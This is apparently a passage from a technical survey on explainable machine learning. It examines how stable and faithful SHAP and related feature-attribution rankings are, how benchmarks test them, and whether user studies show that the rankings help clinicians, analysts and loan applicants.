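$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

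The distance between two features' score distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least 0.9 apart. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means that the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart and that a single run would reverse the two features about 3% of the time.

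Conti and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME, with DiCE (which looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction) and with random scores. For a random forest, these are the shares of cases in which one method's k was at least as large as the other's:

| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
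| Mobile phone prices | 96% | 16% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |

SHAP also did better than DiCE on all four datasets, and results were similar for three other kinds of model. But on the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's sample was large enough to give nearly identical scores every time, which guarantees perfect separation. A method that always gave the columns fixed scores in alphabetical order would do equally well, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get the highest possible stability. The phone and heart disease results are therefore more informative about how the methods compare when both are noisy.

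The measure can also understate how stable a ranking is. If two scores rise and fall together from run to run, their distributions may overlap even though their order never changes. Counting how often the order reverses avoids this problem.

### The draw of background data

Hwang and colleagues studied the background draw using four datasets and five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They explained each test case five times, with a new background of 100 cases each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They also tried other ways of choosing the background, including CTE ("compress then explain"), which selects cases that together resemble the full training data.

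Each person's consensus leading feature is the one with the largest average absolute score over the five runs. The table gives results for Kernel SHAP on the FT-Transformer. GMSC is Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments.

| Dataset and background | Runs that rank the consensus leader first | Pairs of runs with different leaders | People whose leader changed at least once |
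|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, random | 96–97% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes, random | 96–97% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| GMSC, random | 70.2% | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| GMSC, CTE | 80.3% | 32.0% | 62.0% |

The first column of percentages slightly overstates agreement, because each run helped choose the consensus it was compared with. GMSC has only ten features, so Kernel SHAP covered every feature set, and the disagreement there must come from the background data. The contrast with the diabetes data is partly due to dataset size. Two random samples of 100 from the 313 diabetes training cases share about 32 cases on average, while two from GMSC's 36,000 share almost none.

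An interventional score is an average over the background cases, so its error also shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. On GMSC, using 1,600 random cases instead of 100 reduced the share of comparisons with different top threes from 49% to 19%, but it takes 16 times as many model runs. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 people with 100 background cases, or roughly ten seconds per person. With 1,600 cases, each person would take nearly three minutes.

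Summarising the training data as 100 typical cases with K-means clustering is a less computationally demanding way to stabilise the ranking. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for the decision tree on GMSC, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The typical cases amount to a different reference population. Fixing the random seed has a similar weakness, since it repeats one draw that may not be representative.

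### Why small distances can hide a new ranking

Researchers often measure stability by the Euclidean distance between two sets of scores. By this measure, the explanations in the study looked very stable. The share of comparisons in which the distance exceeded the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Yet the top three features on GMSC changed in 10 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the choice of background.

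Whether a ranking changes between runs depends on the gaps between scores, which the Euclidean distance between the runs does not measure. If one run gives income 0.050 and debt 0.048, and another gives income 0.048 and debt 0.050, the distance is only about 0.003, but the leading feature has changed. If income instead fell from 0.30 to 0.20 while debt stayed at 0.05, the distance would be 0.10 and the ranking would stay the same. When two scores differ by g, a change of just over g/√2 in the right direction reverses their order.

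The threshold was also lenient. Hwang and colleagues based it on how far apart two explanations would be if a total score of 0.4 were spread over the features partly at random, which gives about 0.125 for ten features. On GMSC, scores from random backgrounds were on average within 0.01 of those from the full training data, so the gap could have been ten times as large and still have been under the threshold.

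A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but for several kinds of model on GMSC they had more stable ones. This may be because many people in that dataset have small scores with small gaps between them.

### Small changes in the input

People expect similar cases to have similar explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews evidence that methods that alter the input, such as LIME, are less consistent under small changes than gradient methods. The difference probably comes from how people use the methods, since a version of LIME for continuous data gives the same average result as SmoothGrad when both use the same random noise.

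However, an explanation should sometimes change. In the earlier credit score example, income scored −40 and late payments −30 for an applicant who earned $40,000. If she earned $43,000, income would score −28 and late payments would rank first. The model is linear and both explanations are exact, so the new ranking is correct.

The change in the explanation therefore has to be compared with some other change. Conti and colleagues describe three measures by Agarwal and others that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. A large change in the scores is reasonable if the output jumps because the applicant crosses an age limit, but more suspicious if the output barely moves.

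SmoothGrad reduces this sensitivity by averaging explanations over nearby inputs, but the average no longer describes the exact case. An analyst can instead report how much the scores vary in a region around the case, as explanation cards for local stability do.

### Retraining and equally accurate models

A retrained model may predict equally well and use different features. Suppose that x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are copies of each other, and a lender fits

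$$f(x)=w\,x_1+(c-w)\,x_2$$

Every choice of w gives the same predictions on real cases. The interventional scores are w(x<sub>1</sub> − E[x<sub>1</sub>]) and (c − w)(x<sub>2</sub> − E[x<sub>2</sub>]). With c = 1, x<sub>1</sub> ranks first when w = 0.8 and x<sub>2</sub> ranks first when w = 0.2. The data cannot determine w, so w depends on training details such as the random starting weights.

*The Attribution Impossibility* compares this effect with noise in Kernel SHAP, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs). A pair counts as unstable if the less common order appears in more than 10% of runs. Recomputing the scores of one neural network with new backgrounds of 50 cases made 11% of pairs unstable, and backgrounds of 200 cases reduced this to 4%. Training 20 networks from different starting points made 87% of pairs unstable.

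That dataset has only 569 patients. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that retraining generally mattered more than recomputation on their two small datasets, but less on the two with about 45,000 cases. An analyst should therefore measure both effects before deciding whether to take more samples or work on the model.

Retraining can change the reasons people receive. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different top reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

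### The impossibility argument

The same paper, a May 2026 preprint by independent researchers, argues that no global ranking can have three properties when features are collinear:

- The ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of scores, which concerns their total.

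Suppose that salary and taxable income are almost interchangeable. One training run produces a model in which salary scores 0.30 and taxable income 0.10. Another run produces an equally accurate model with the scores reversed. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models, whichever feature it puts first.

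That completes the proof, so the important question is when training can produce both models. The paper shows by symmetry that the two orders are equally likely if swapping the features would not change the distribution of the data and the training procedure treats all features alike. In the breast cancer data, which come close to this case, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of models.

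The paper also claims that the result holds for any correlation above zero, but its proof works only if the data are symmetric. If only salary affects repayment, and age has a correlation of 0.5 with salary, a well-trained model will almost always rank salary first. In the paper's own results on Lending Club data, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, yet the ranking was stable in all three, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

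Uncorrelated features can also change places if they matter equally. Collinearity makes the changes larger. In a linear regression with n cases, noise variance σ² and two standardised features with correlation ρ, the paper gives this lower bound for unbiased estimates of the coefficients:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j-\hat\beta_k)\ge\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

A correlation of 0.98 makes the bound 50 times as large as for uncorrelated features. More data reduce the bound, so they can settle the order of the features if the true coefficients differ, but not if the coefficients are equal.

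The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical deductions, but Lean cannot verify that a lender's data meet the proofs' assumptions. The theorem still allows a complete and faithful ranking for a single model. A refused applicant can therefore get a correct ranking for the model used to refuse her, though she may reasonably object that an equally good model would have produced a different reason.

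To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of models. They call this a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. But the estimate can also be too high, because by their figures a pair that reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, about two would cross it by chance, which may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features counted as unstable.

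### Does completeness of scores make rankings less stable?

If scores must add up to a fixed total, one feature's gain is another's loss. The paper uses this to argue that completeness makes score differences more variable. Take a group of m features whose scores sum to a constant, and suppose that each score has variance σ² and each pair has the same covariance. The sum does not vary, so

$$0=m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_j,\phi_k)$$

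The covariance is therefore −σ²/(m − 1), and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j-\phi_k)=2\sigma^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_j,\phi_k)=2\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{m-1}$$

If two scores were independent and each had variance σ², their difference would have variance 2σ². The actual variance of the difference is twice that for a pair, but only 11% larger for a group of ten.

The derivation is correct but holds only under narrow conditions. Completeness fixes the total over all features, but a correlated group's share of that total can vary. The total also changes when retraining changes the prediction, so the paper does not apply the factor to retrained models. On the breast cancer data, retraining made 41% of pairs unstable for TreeSHAP and 91% for permutation importance, which is not constrained by completeness. Completeness is therefore not a good reason to expect SHAP rankings to change more than others.

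### Ranges, ties and groups

An analyst who cannot remove the variation can report it. Hwang and colleagues summarise the five runs for the applicant at the start of this section as follows:

| Feature | Median score | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Size of loan | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
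| Length of loan | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature ranked in her top three in four or more of the five runs, so no list of three main reasons is reliable for her. She is an extreme case, since the median person in the German Credit data had three such features. Five runs give only a rough range, and a sixth could widen it. The table also doesn't show the effect of retraining, because every run used the same model.

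Another approach is to rank two features only if the confidence intervals for their scores do not overlap, and otherwise to report a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested this on artificial data with correlations of 0.5 within groups of features. The rate of reversals after retraining fell from 16% to 0.2%, but the method ranked only about 55% of the pairs. Reporting ties can still help a lender avoid naming one feature as the main reason for a decision when another is tied with it.

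DASH, the researchers' preferred remedy, averages each feature's global SHAP score over many retrained models. In the same test, it cut reversals to 3.8% while still ranking every pair. It was much less effective for the two tumour measurements, whose order still reversed in 30% of comparisons after averaging 25 models. The reported rate of zero for 50 models is probably an artefact, because the researchers had only 50 models to average. By their own formula, it would take about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

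Averages are almost never exactly equal, so DASH also needs a rule for declaring ties. The paper divides the average difference between two scores by its standard error and treats the pair as unstable if the result is below 1.96. With 25 models, a pair can pass this test when its average difference is only 0.4 standard deviations. Passing is evidence for the order of the average scores, but at that difference about a third of single retrained models would still reverse the order.

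Averaged scores may not describe any model the lender uses. In the salary example, averaging the two models' scores gives both features 0.20, although each model relies mainly on a different one. The average suits a researcher who wants to know which features are useful for prediction in general. An applicant who asks why a particular model refused her needs that model's scores, with a warning if their order would probably change after retraining.

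Conditional value functions can also produce ties, because they give exact copies of a feature equal scores, as in the earlier copied-feature example. Retraining therefore cannot reverse the order of the copies. The paper argues that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem when features have equal causal effects, but its test used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which by its own account is not the same as conditional SHAP. When features are only strongly correlated, small differences in their scores remain and the order can still change.

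Grouping correlated features avoids ranking them against each other. The scores of the two copies sum to c(x<sub>1</sub> − E[x<sub>1</sub>]) for any value of w, so the group's total is stable even when the individual scores change. Groups can also be easier to separate when only the computation varies. In Conti and colleagues' tests of LIME on the churn data, the top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, but the top four were clearly separate in only about 30%.

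The analyst still has to decide which features belong together, and a group with a stable total may be too broad to be useful. If income and debt keep swapping ranks, "income and debt" is a more reliable reason for refusal than either feature alone, but it gives the applicant less to act on.

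## How a ranking can be tested against the model

Nobody can look up the correct ranking for a trained model. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note that anyone who already knew which features mattered would not need a method to estimate their importance. Even full knowledge of the model doesn't determine a single correct ranking. In the credit score example, we knew every coefficient, yet correctly computed explanations still disagreed.

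Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which attributions reflect what a model does. They delete the top-ranked features, retrain the model without those features, randomise the model's weights, or try the attribution method on data or models whose effects they already know.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the top-ranked feature with a fill-in value, such as zero or the average, and runs the model again. She then replaces the second feature as well, and so on down the ranking. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking scores. An insertion test starts from an input of only fill-in values and restores the features in ranked order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

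A deletion test favors methods that find the features the output depends on, which may not be the features that suffice to produce it. Suppose a lender gives 40 points to anyone with savings, a guarantor or both, and 30 points for a steady job. An applicant with all three scores 70. Deleting her savings leaves the score at 70, because the guarantor still earns the 40 points, while deleting her job lowers it to 40. But if the test keeps only one feature, savings earn 40 points and the job only 30. The Shapley value gives the job 30 and the other two features 20 each, so it does well if the test deletes the top feature and badly if the test keeps only that feature.

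Other tests compare the sizes of the scores with changes in the output. One of them, explanation infidelity, is

$$E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where I is a random change to the input and lower values are better. For a linear model the gradient gets a perfect zero, because the coefficients times the changes equal the change in the output. SHAP scores generally do not, since they are shares of a total and not rates of change.

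Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests of these three types can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They analyse eight published tests and conclude that the results differ because each test checks a different claim one could read into the scores, not because of measurement error.

### How the fill-in value affects the result

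A deletion test needs values for absent features, just as SHAP does, and it favours methods that use the same ones. Take the applicant with the average income of $50,000 and five late payments, whose credit score is 450. Suppose the test counts the size of the change in her score, whether up or down:

| What the test does to a feature | Change for income | Change for late payments | Ranking that wins | A method that gives it |
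|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | −200 | +50 | Income first | Gradient times input |
| Sets it to the average | 0 | +30 | Late payments first | SHAP |
| Adds one unit | +4 | −10 | Late payments first | Gradient |

The changes in the first and second rows are the gradient-times-input and SHAP scores, respectively, with their signs reversed. The test therefore shows only which method uses the same fill-in value as the test. The LendingClub experiment that favoured interventional scores had the same weakness.

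In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, which methods get the best possible deletion score depends on what the test puts in place of the deleted features. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time all get that score if the test fills in zeros. If it adds random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score.

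They also tested more than 15 methods on a network that classifies photographs. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly depending on the fill-in. Their ranking by insertion score was more stable, but 80% of that score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. None of the existing fill-ins they tried both removed the information in a region and kept the image realistic.

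### Removing features and retraining

A deletion test can be misleading if it produces unrealistic inputs, since the model's output may fall only because the input is strange. To measure this effect, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore explains only about 13 points of the 76-point fall.

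Their remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

The first check of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

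On photographs, the gradient and Integrated Gradients were no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better, one averaging the squares of the noisy gradients and the other taking their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similarly poor result for Deep SHAP on small images, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

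A poor ROAR score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the retrained model is not the one the method explained. Suppose a model uses salary and ignores taxable income, which is a copy of it. A correct explanation ranks salary first. If the analyst removes salary and retrains, the new model learns to use taxable income, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing several shares of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone.

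A good ROAR score can be misleading too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give an example with two coin flips in which the correct label is always the result of the first. Suppose half of all models rely on the first flip and half, wrongly, on the second. An accurate explanation names the flip the model uses, so half the time ROAR removes the second flip, and the retrained model can still predict the label from the first. An explanation that always names the first flip gives no information about the model, yet it gets a better score because ROAR then always removes the flip that determines the label.

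Song and colleagues found the same weakness with real images. Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This seems to happen because following a blurred ranking removes solid patches, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random left an accuracy of 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28%. ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions, had the same problem in 78 of 81 comparisons.

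Blurring has no obvious counterpart in a table of loan applications, but the coin-flip example applies to any data. ROAR measures how much information about the correct answer the data loses when the top-ranked features are removed. This makes it more useful for finding predictive features than for auditing a particular model.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

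The gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its pictures looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranked the pixels similarly before and after randomisation when signs were ignored, but with signs the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the weights are (for Integrated Gradients, this requires a black baseline). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and its SHAP version do respond to random weights.

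A method that fails this test on a given network is a poor choice for finding faults in that network, but passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy pictures never resemble each other. They also ran a different test, in which they covered parts of the image and watched the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients there, although it had done badly on the first test.

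A method can also fail the test without being flawed. Some networks have connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful explanation should barely change too. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test using images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

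### Simulated data with known effects

Simulations come closer to an answer key. Koenen and Wright generated data from the formula

$$Y=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j\,g(X_j)+\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise, so they knew the true effect β<sub>j</sub>g(x<sub>j</sub>) of every feature in every case. They used twelve features and tried straight-line effects, bent lines and sudden jumps, as well as categories. After training a neural network on the data, they measured how closely each feature's scores followed its true effects across 1,000 test cases, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times.

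In another simulation, only half of 20 features had any effect, and they checked whether each case's ten highest-ranked features were the ten that mattered. The two simulations favoured different methods:

| Methods | Following a feature's effect from case to case | Separating useful from useless features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Near chance for numerical features, often reversed for binary ones | Nearly perfect for straight-line effects |
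| Gradient times input | Good for straight lines, much worse for other shapes | Generally weaker, especially when effects are not straight lines |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (average baseline) | Accurate in every setting | Clearly weaker than the SHAP versions |
| Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP | Accurate in every setting, and best for weak effects | Most reliable overall |

If income has a linear effect, its contribution differs from person to person, but its gradient is the same for everyone, so the gradient cannot track the contribution. This constancy helps in the other simulation, because the gradient doesn't vanish for a person whose income is average. But SmoothGrad was poor at separating useful from useless categorical features, perhaps because its added noise was too large. The version of Deep SHAP that handles positive and negative contributions separately did particularly well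 on binary and categorical features.

The baseline mattered most when zero was not a typical value. Methods that compare with zero became less accurate when Koenen and Wright left the data unscaled or only divided each feature by its maximum, and accuracy fell further as the effects became more complex. Using the features' averages as the baseline fixed this for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Centring the data before training also worked, because it makes zero the average.

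This is good evidence that Shapley-based methods can recover separate effects, at least when features neither interact nor correlate. However, the answer key gives the effects in the data, which the network may have learned imperfectly. Also, a constant shift in the scores does not change the correlation, so the first simulation cannot show which baseline is right for ranking one person's features.

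### Models built by hand

To remove the gap between data and network, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand. Each network has one kind of behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another's effect. These are the average squared errors against the expected scores, so lower is better:

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | Logical AND |
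|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

Every method handles the weighted sum, but which methods do best on the other tasks depends on the task. When one feature cancels another, the gradient inside the network can be zero, and the gradient methods then give both features a score of zero. Shapley sampling does better because it also tests the features separately.

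Lee and colleagues attribute Kernel SHAP's errors to the linear model it fits. For the AND network, a more likely cause is that the method sampled too few feature sets, since fitting the linear model to all of them would give the exact Shapley values. Shapley sampling estimates the same values and was far more accurate.

Even here, the answer key depends on a choice, because Lee and colleagues derived it by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. Integrated Gradients matches the key exactly in the column where one feature changes another's weight. Some of Shapley sampling's error in that column probably comes only from dividing interactions differently from the key.

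The benchmark is most convincing as a check on software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network with some irrelevant features, and Lee and colleagues traced this to how a popular software library implemented the method. With the correct settings, the error fell to zero.

They also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means that the explanation singles out that word, removing one piece of text at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Integrated Gradients had been perfect on the AND network. One likely reason it did worst here is that it averages over points between the baseline and the input, and the points between two words have no meaning.

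### Whether benchmarks agree

Researchers built shared benchmarks to make such comparisons routine. XAI-Bench (2021) supplied artificial tabular datasets with known distributions. OpenXAI (2022) combined real datasets, trained models and a generator of artificial data, and Quantus (2023) collected more than 30 evaluation measures. Lee and colleagues point out that OpenXAI's reference explanations for artificial data are correct for the most accurate possible model, but a trained model may be less accurate.

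More recent benchmarks have not found a single best method. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared methods on measures of faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and Kernel SHAP's average rank ranged from 2.0 to 6.6 depending on the measure. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which used artificial tables as well as census and credit data, also found that no method was best throughout. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Tomsett and others in which the method ranked highest on one faithfulness measure was often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

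Using several measures is better than relying on one, but averaging their results can hide the effect of the values each test fills in. If some tests fill in zeros and others fill in averages, a method's mean rank depends on how many tests of each type the benchmark contains.

### What a good score justifies

Shanklin and colleagues argue that how an explanation is used should determine how it is tested. Their example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give for a credit denial. It groups related features into reasons, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and reports the reasons with the largest baseline Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues construct a faithfulness test on which the procedure's choice always gets the highest possible score. The test uses the same reference profile and the same weights as the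 Shapley value, so the top score doesn't show that the bank chose the right profile.

United States guidance requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the creditor actually scored, but it accepts comparisons either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Compared with the average applicant, the woman with an income of $40,000 and five late payments loses 40 points for income and 30 for late payments. If those who only just passed earn $45,000 and have one late payment on average, she loses 20 points for income and 40 for late payments compared with them. The main reason is therefore income in the first comparison and late payments in the second, and each ranking would get a perfect score on a deletion test that used the same averages as its comparison.

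A good score on such a test therefore justifies a narrow statement, such as "replacing her income with the average would have changed her score more than replacing her other entry with its average". It also gives some reason to trust the software on similar models. It doesn't show that the average was the right comparison, that she would be approved if she earned more, or that income affects repayment.

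## Whether the rankings help the people who use them

An explanation can do well on every test against the model and still be of no use to the person who reads it. Studies with users measure four different outcomes, often without separating them:

- whether people like the explanation, for example because they find it clear or trustworthy
- whether they understand the model better, so that they can predict what it will do
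- whether they rely on the model appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong
- whether they make better decisions

A doctor may like a chart that she misreads. The chart may also lead her to follow the model more often, which improves her decisions only if the model is right when she would have been wrong.

### Agreement with people's intuitions

Lundberg and Lee included a small user study in the 2017 SHAP paper. They described two simple scoring rules to online workers and asked them to divide the result among the inputs. In the first task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the 2 points of a patient who had both. In the second task, 52 people divided $5 that three men had won because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the other two answered four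 and none.

The Shapley value gives each symptom 1 point, the average of the 5 points it adds when it comes first and the 3 it subtracts when it comes second. The Shapley values for the three men are $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

This is evidence that the Shapley value matches common ideas about sharing credit, at least in two small cases. But the participants already knew the whole rule, and nobody tested whether people who see only the scores can work out how a model behaves. The sickness example suggests they might struggle. If the patient's fever went away, her sickness score would rise from 2 to 5, but a reader who saw a score of +1 for each symptom would probably expect it to fall.

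### Approval is not understanding

Clinicians tend to rate SHAP explanations highly. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. Five clinicians also rated the explanations well in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, but the paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

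*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), although satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study did not test whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly.

Studies that asked users about their understanding of SHAP found gaps. Heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP, but one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels and units unclear. A brief explanation resolved the confusion. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which studied patients with the nerve disease ALS, concluded that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

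Technical training does not prevent people from misreading these explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted them too much.

Galinkin describes a more direct test of understanding, by Arora and others. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help them. They did significantly better when shown the coefficients of a simple linear model trained to imitate the language model. Those coefficients describe how words affect predictions in general, which may be more useful for planning an edit than scores for a single review.

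How much explanations help people understand a model varies with the type of explanation and the dataset. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews studies in which some formats helped people predict a model's output, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions. It also notes that people often think they understand more than they do.

### Common misreadings

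Users can mistake a feature's high relevance score for evidence that the feature causes the outcome. A clinician in the heart study expected NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases when it is under strain, to be the most relevant feature, and the explanation ranked it first. The high score means that the model's prediction depended on the measurement, not that the substance itself was harming the patient.

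The clinician's remark also shows how easily a familiar ranking can reassure people. A model can use the expected feature and still give it far too much weight, or be wrong about this patient for another reason.

People may also read a score as advice on what to change, which is unsafe, as the fever example and the earlier impossibility theorem show. Less obviously, they may misunderstand what the patient is being compared with. One participant in the heart study wanted the display to include normal ranges, as laboratory reports do. SHAP usually compares a patient with the average of the background data, which for a hospital model may come from very ill people. A blood value that is worse than a healthy person's but better than the average inpatient's could therefore lower the predicted risk. A doctor who assumes the comparison is with a healthy person would then conclude that the value is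 normal.

### Why studies need a prediction-only control

A prediction may help people by itself, so a study of whether an explanation helps has to compare the prediction plus the explanation with the prediction alone. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians predictions of patients' risk of death without any explanation. The clinicians' estimates became more accurate, although their main decisions about palliative care and advance planning did not change. If the researchers had added SHAP plots without a prediction-only group for comparison, they might have credited the plots with the improvement.

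Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 159 people to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct. Showing them SHAP explanations as well as the model's confidence score made no significant difference to their performance.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) had professional fraud analysts use explanations from LIME, SHAP and a method for tree-based models. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding an explanation recovered part of the loss. Without the data-only condition, the explanations would have looked more helpful than they were. In 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work and found no evidence that the explanations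 were useful.

Even a gain over the control doesn't prove that the content of the explanation helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Highlighting words according to LIME improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Researchers can therefore learn more by adding a condition with meaningless or faulty explanations.

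### Lung cancer: a gain that may not come from SHAP

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would control patients' lung cancer. Each physician judged ten patients from their records, then judged them again with the model's prediction and SHAP plots. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% (p = 0.043).

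The study had no prediction-only condition, so the plots may have contributed nothing to the gain. The gain is also less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians became more accurate mainly by answering yes more often. Before they saw the tool, they correctly identified 72% of the patients whose disease was controlled, and afterwards they identified 87%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that they recognised only about 29% of the other patients before and 24% afterwards. The disease was controlled in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who answered yes every time would also have been right 65% of the time.

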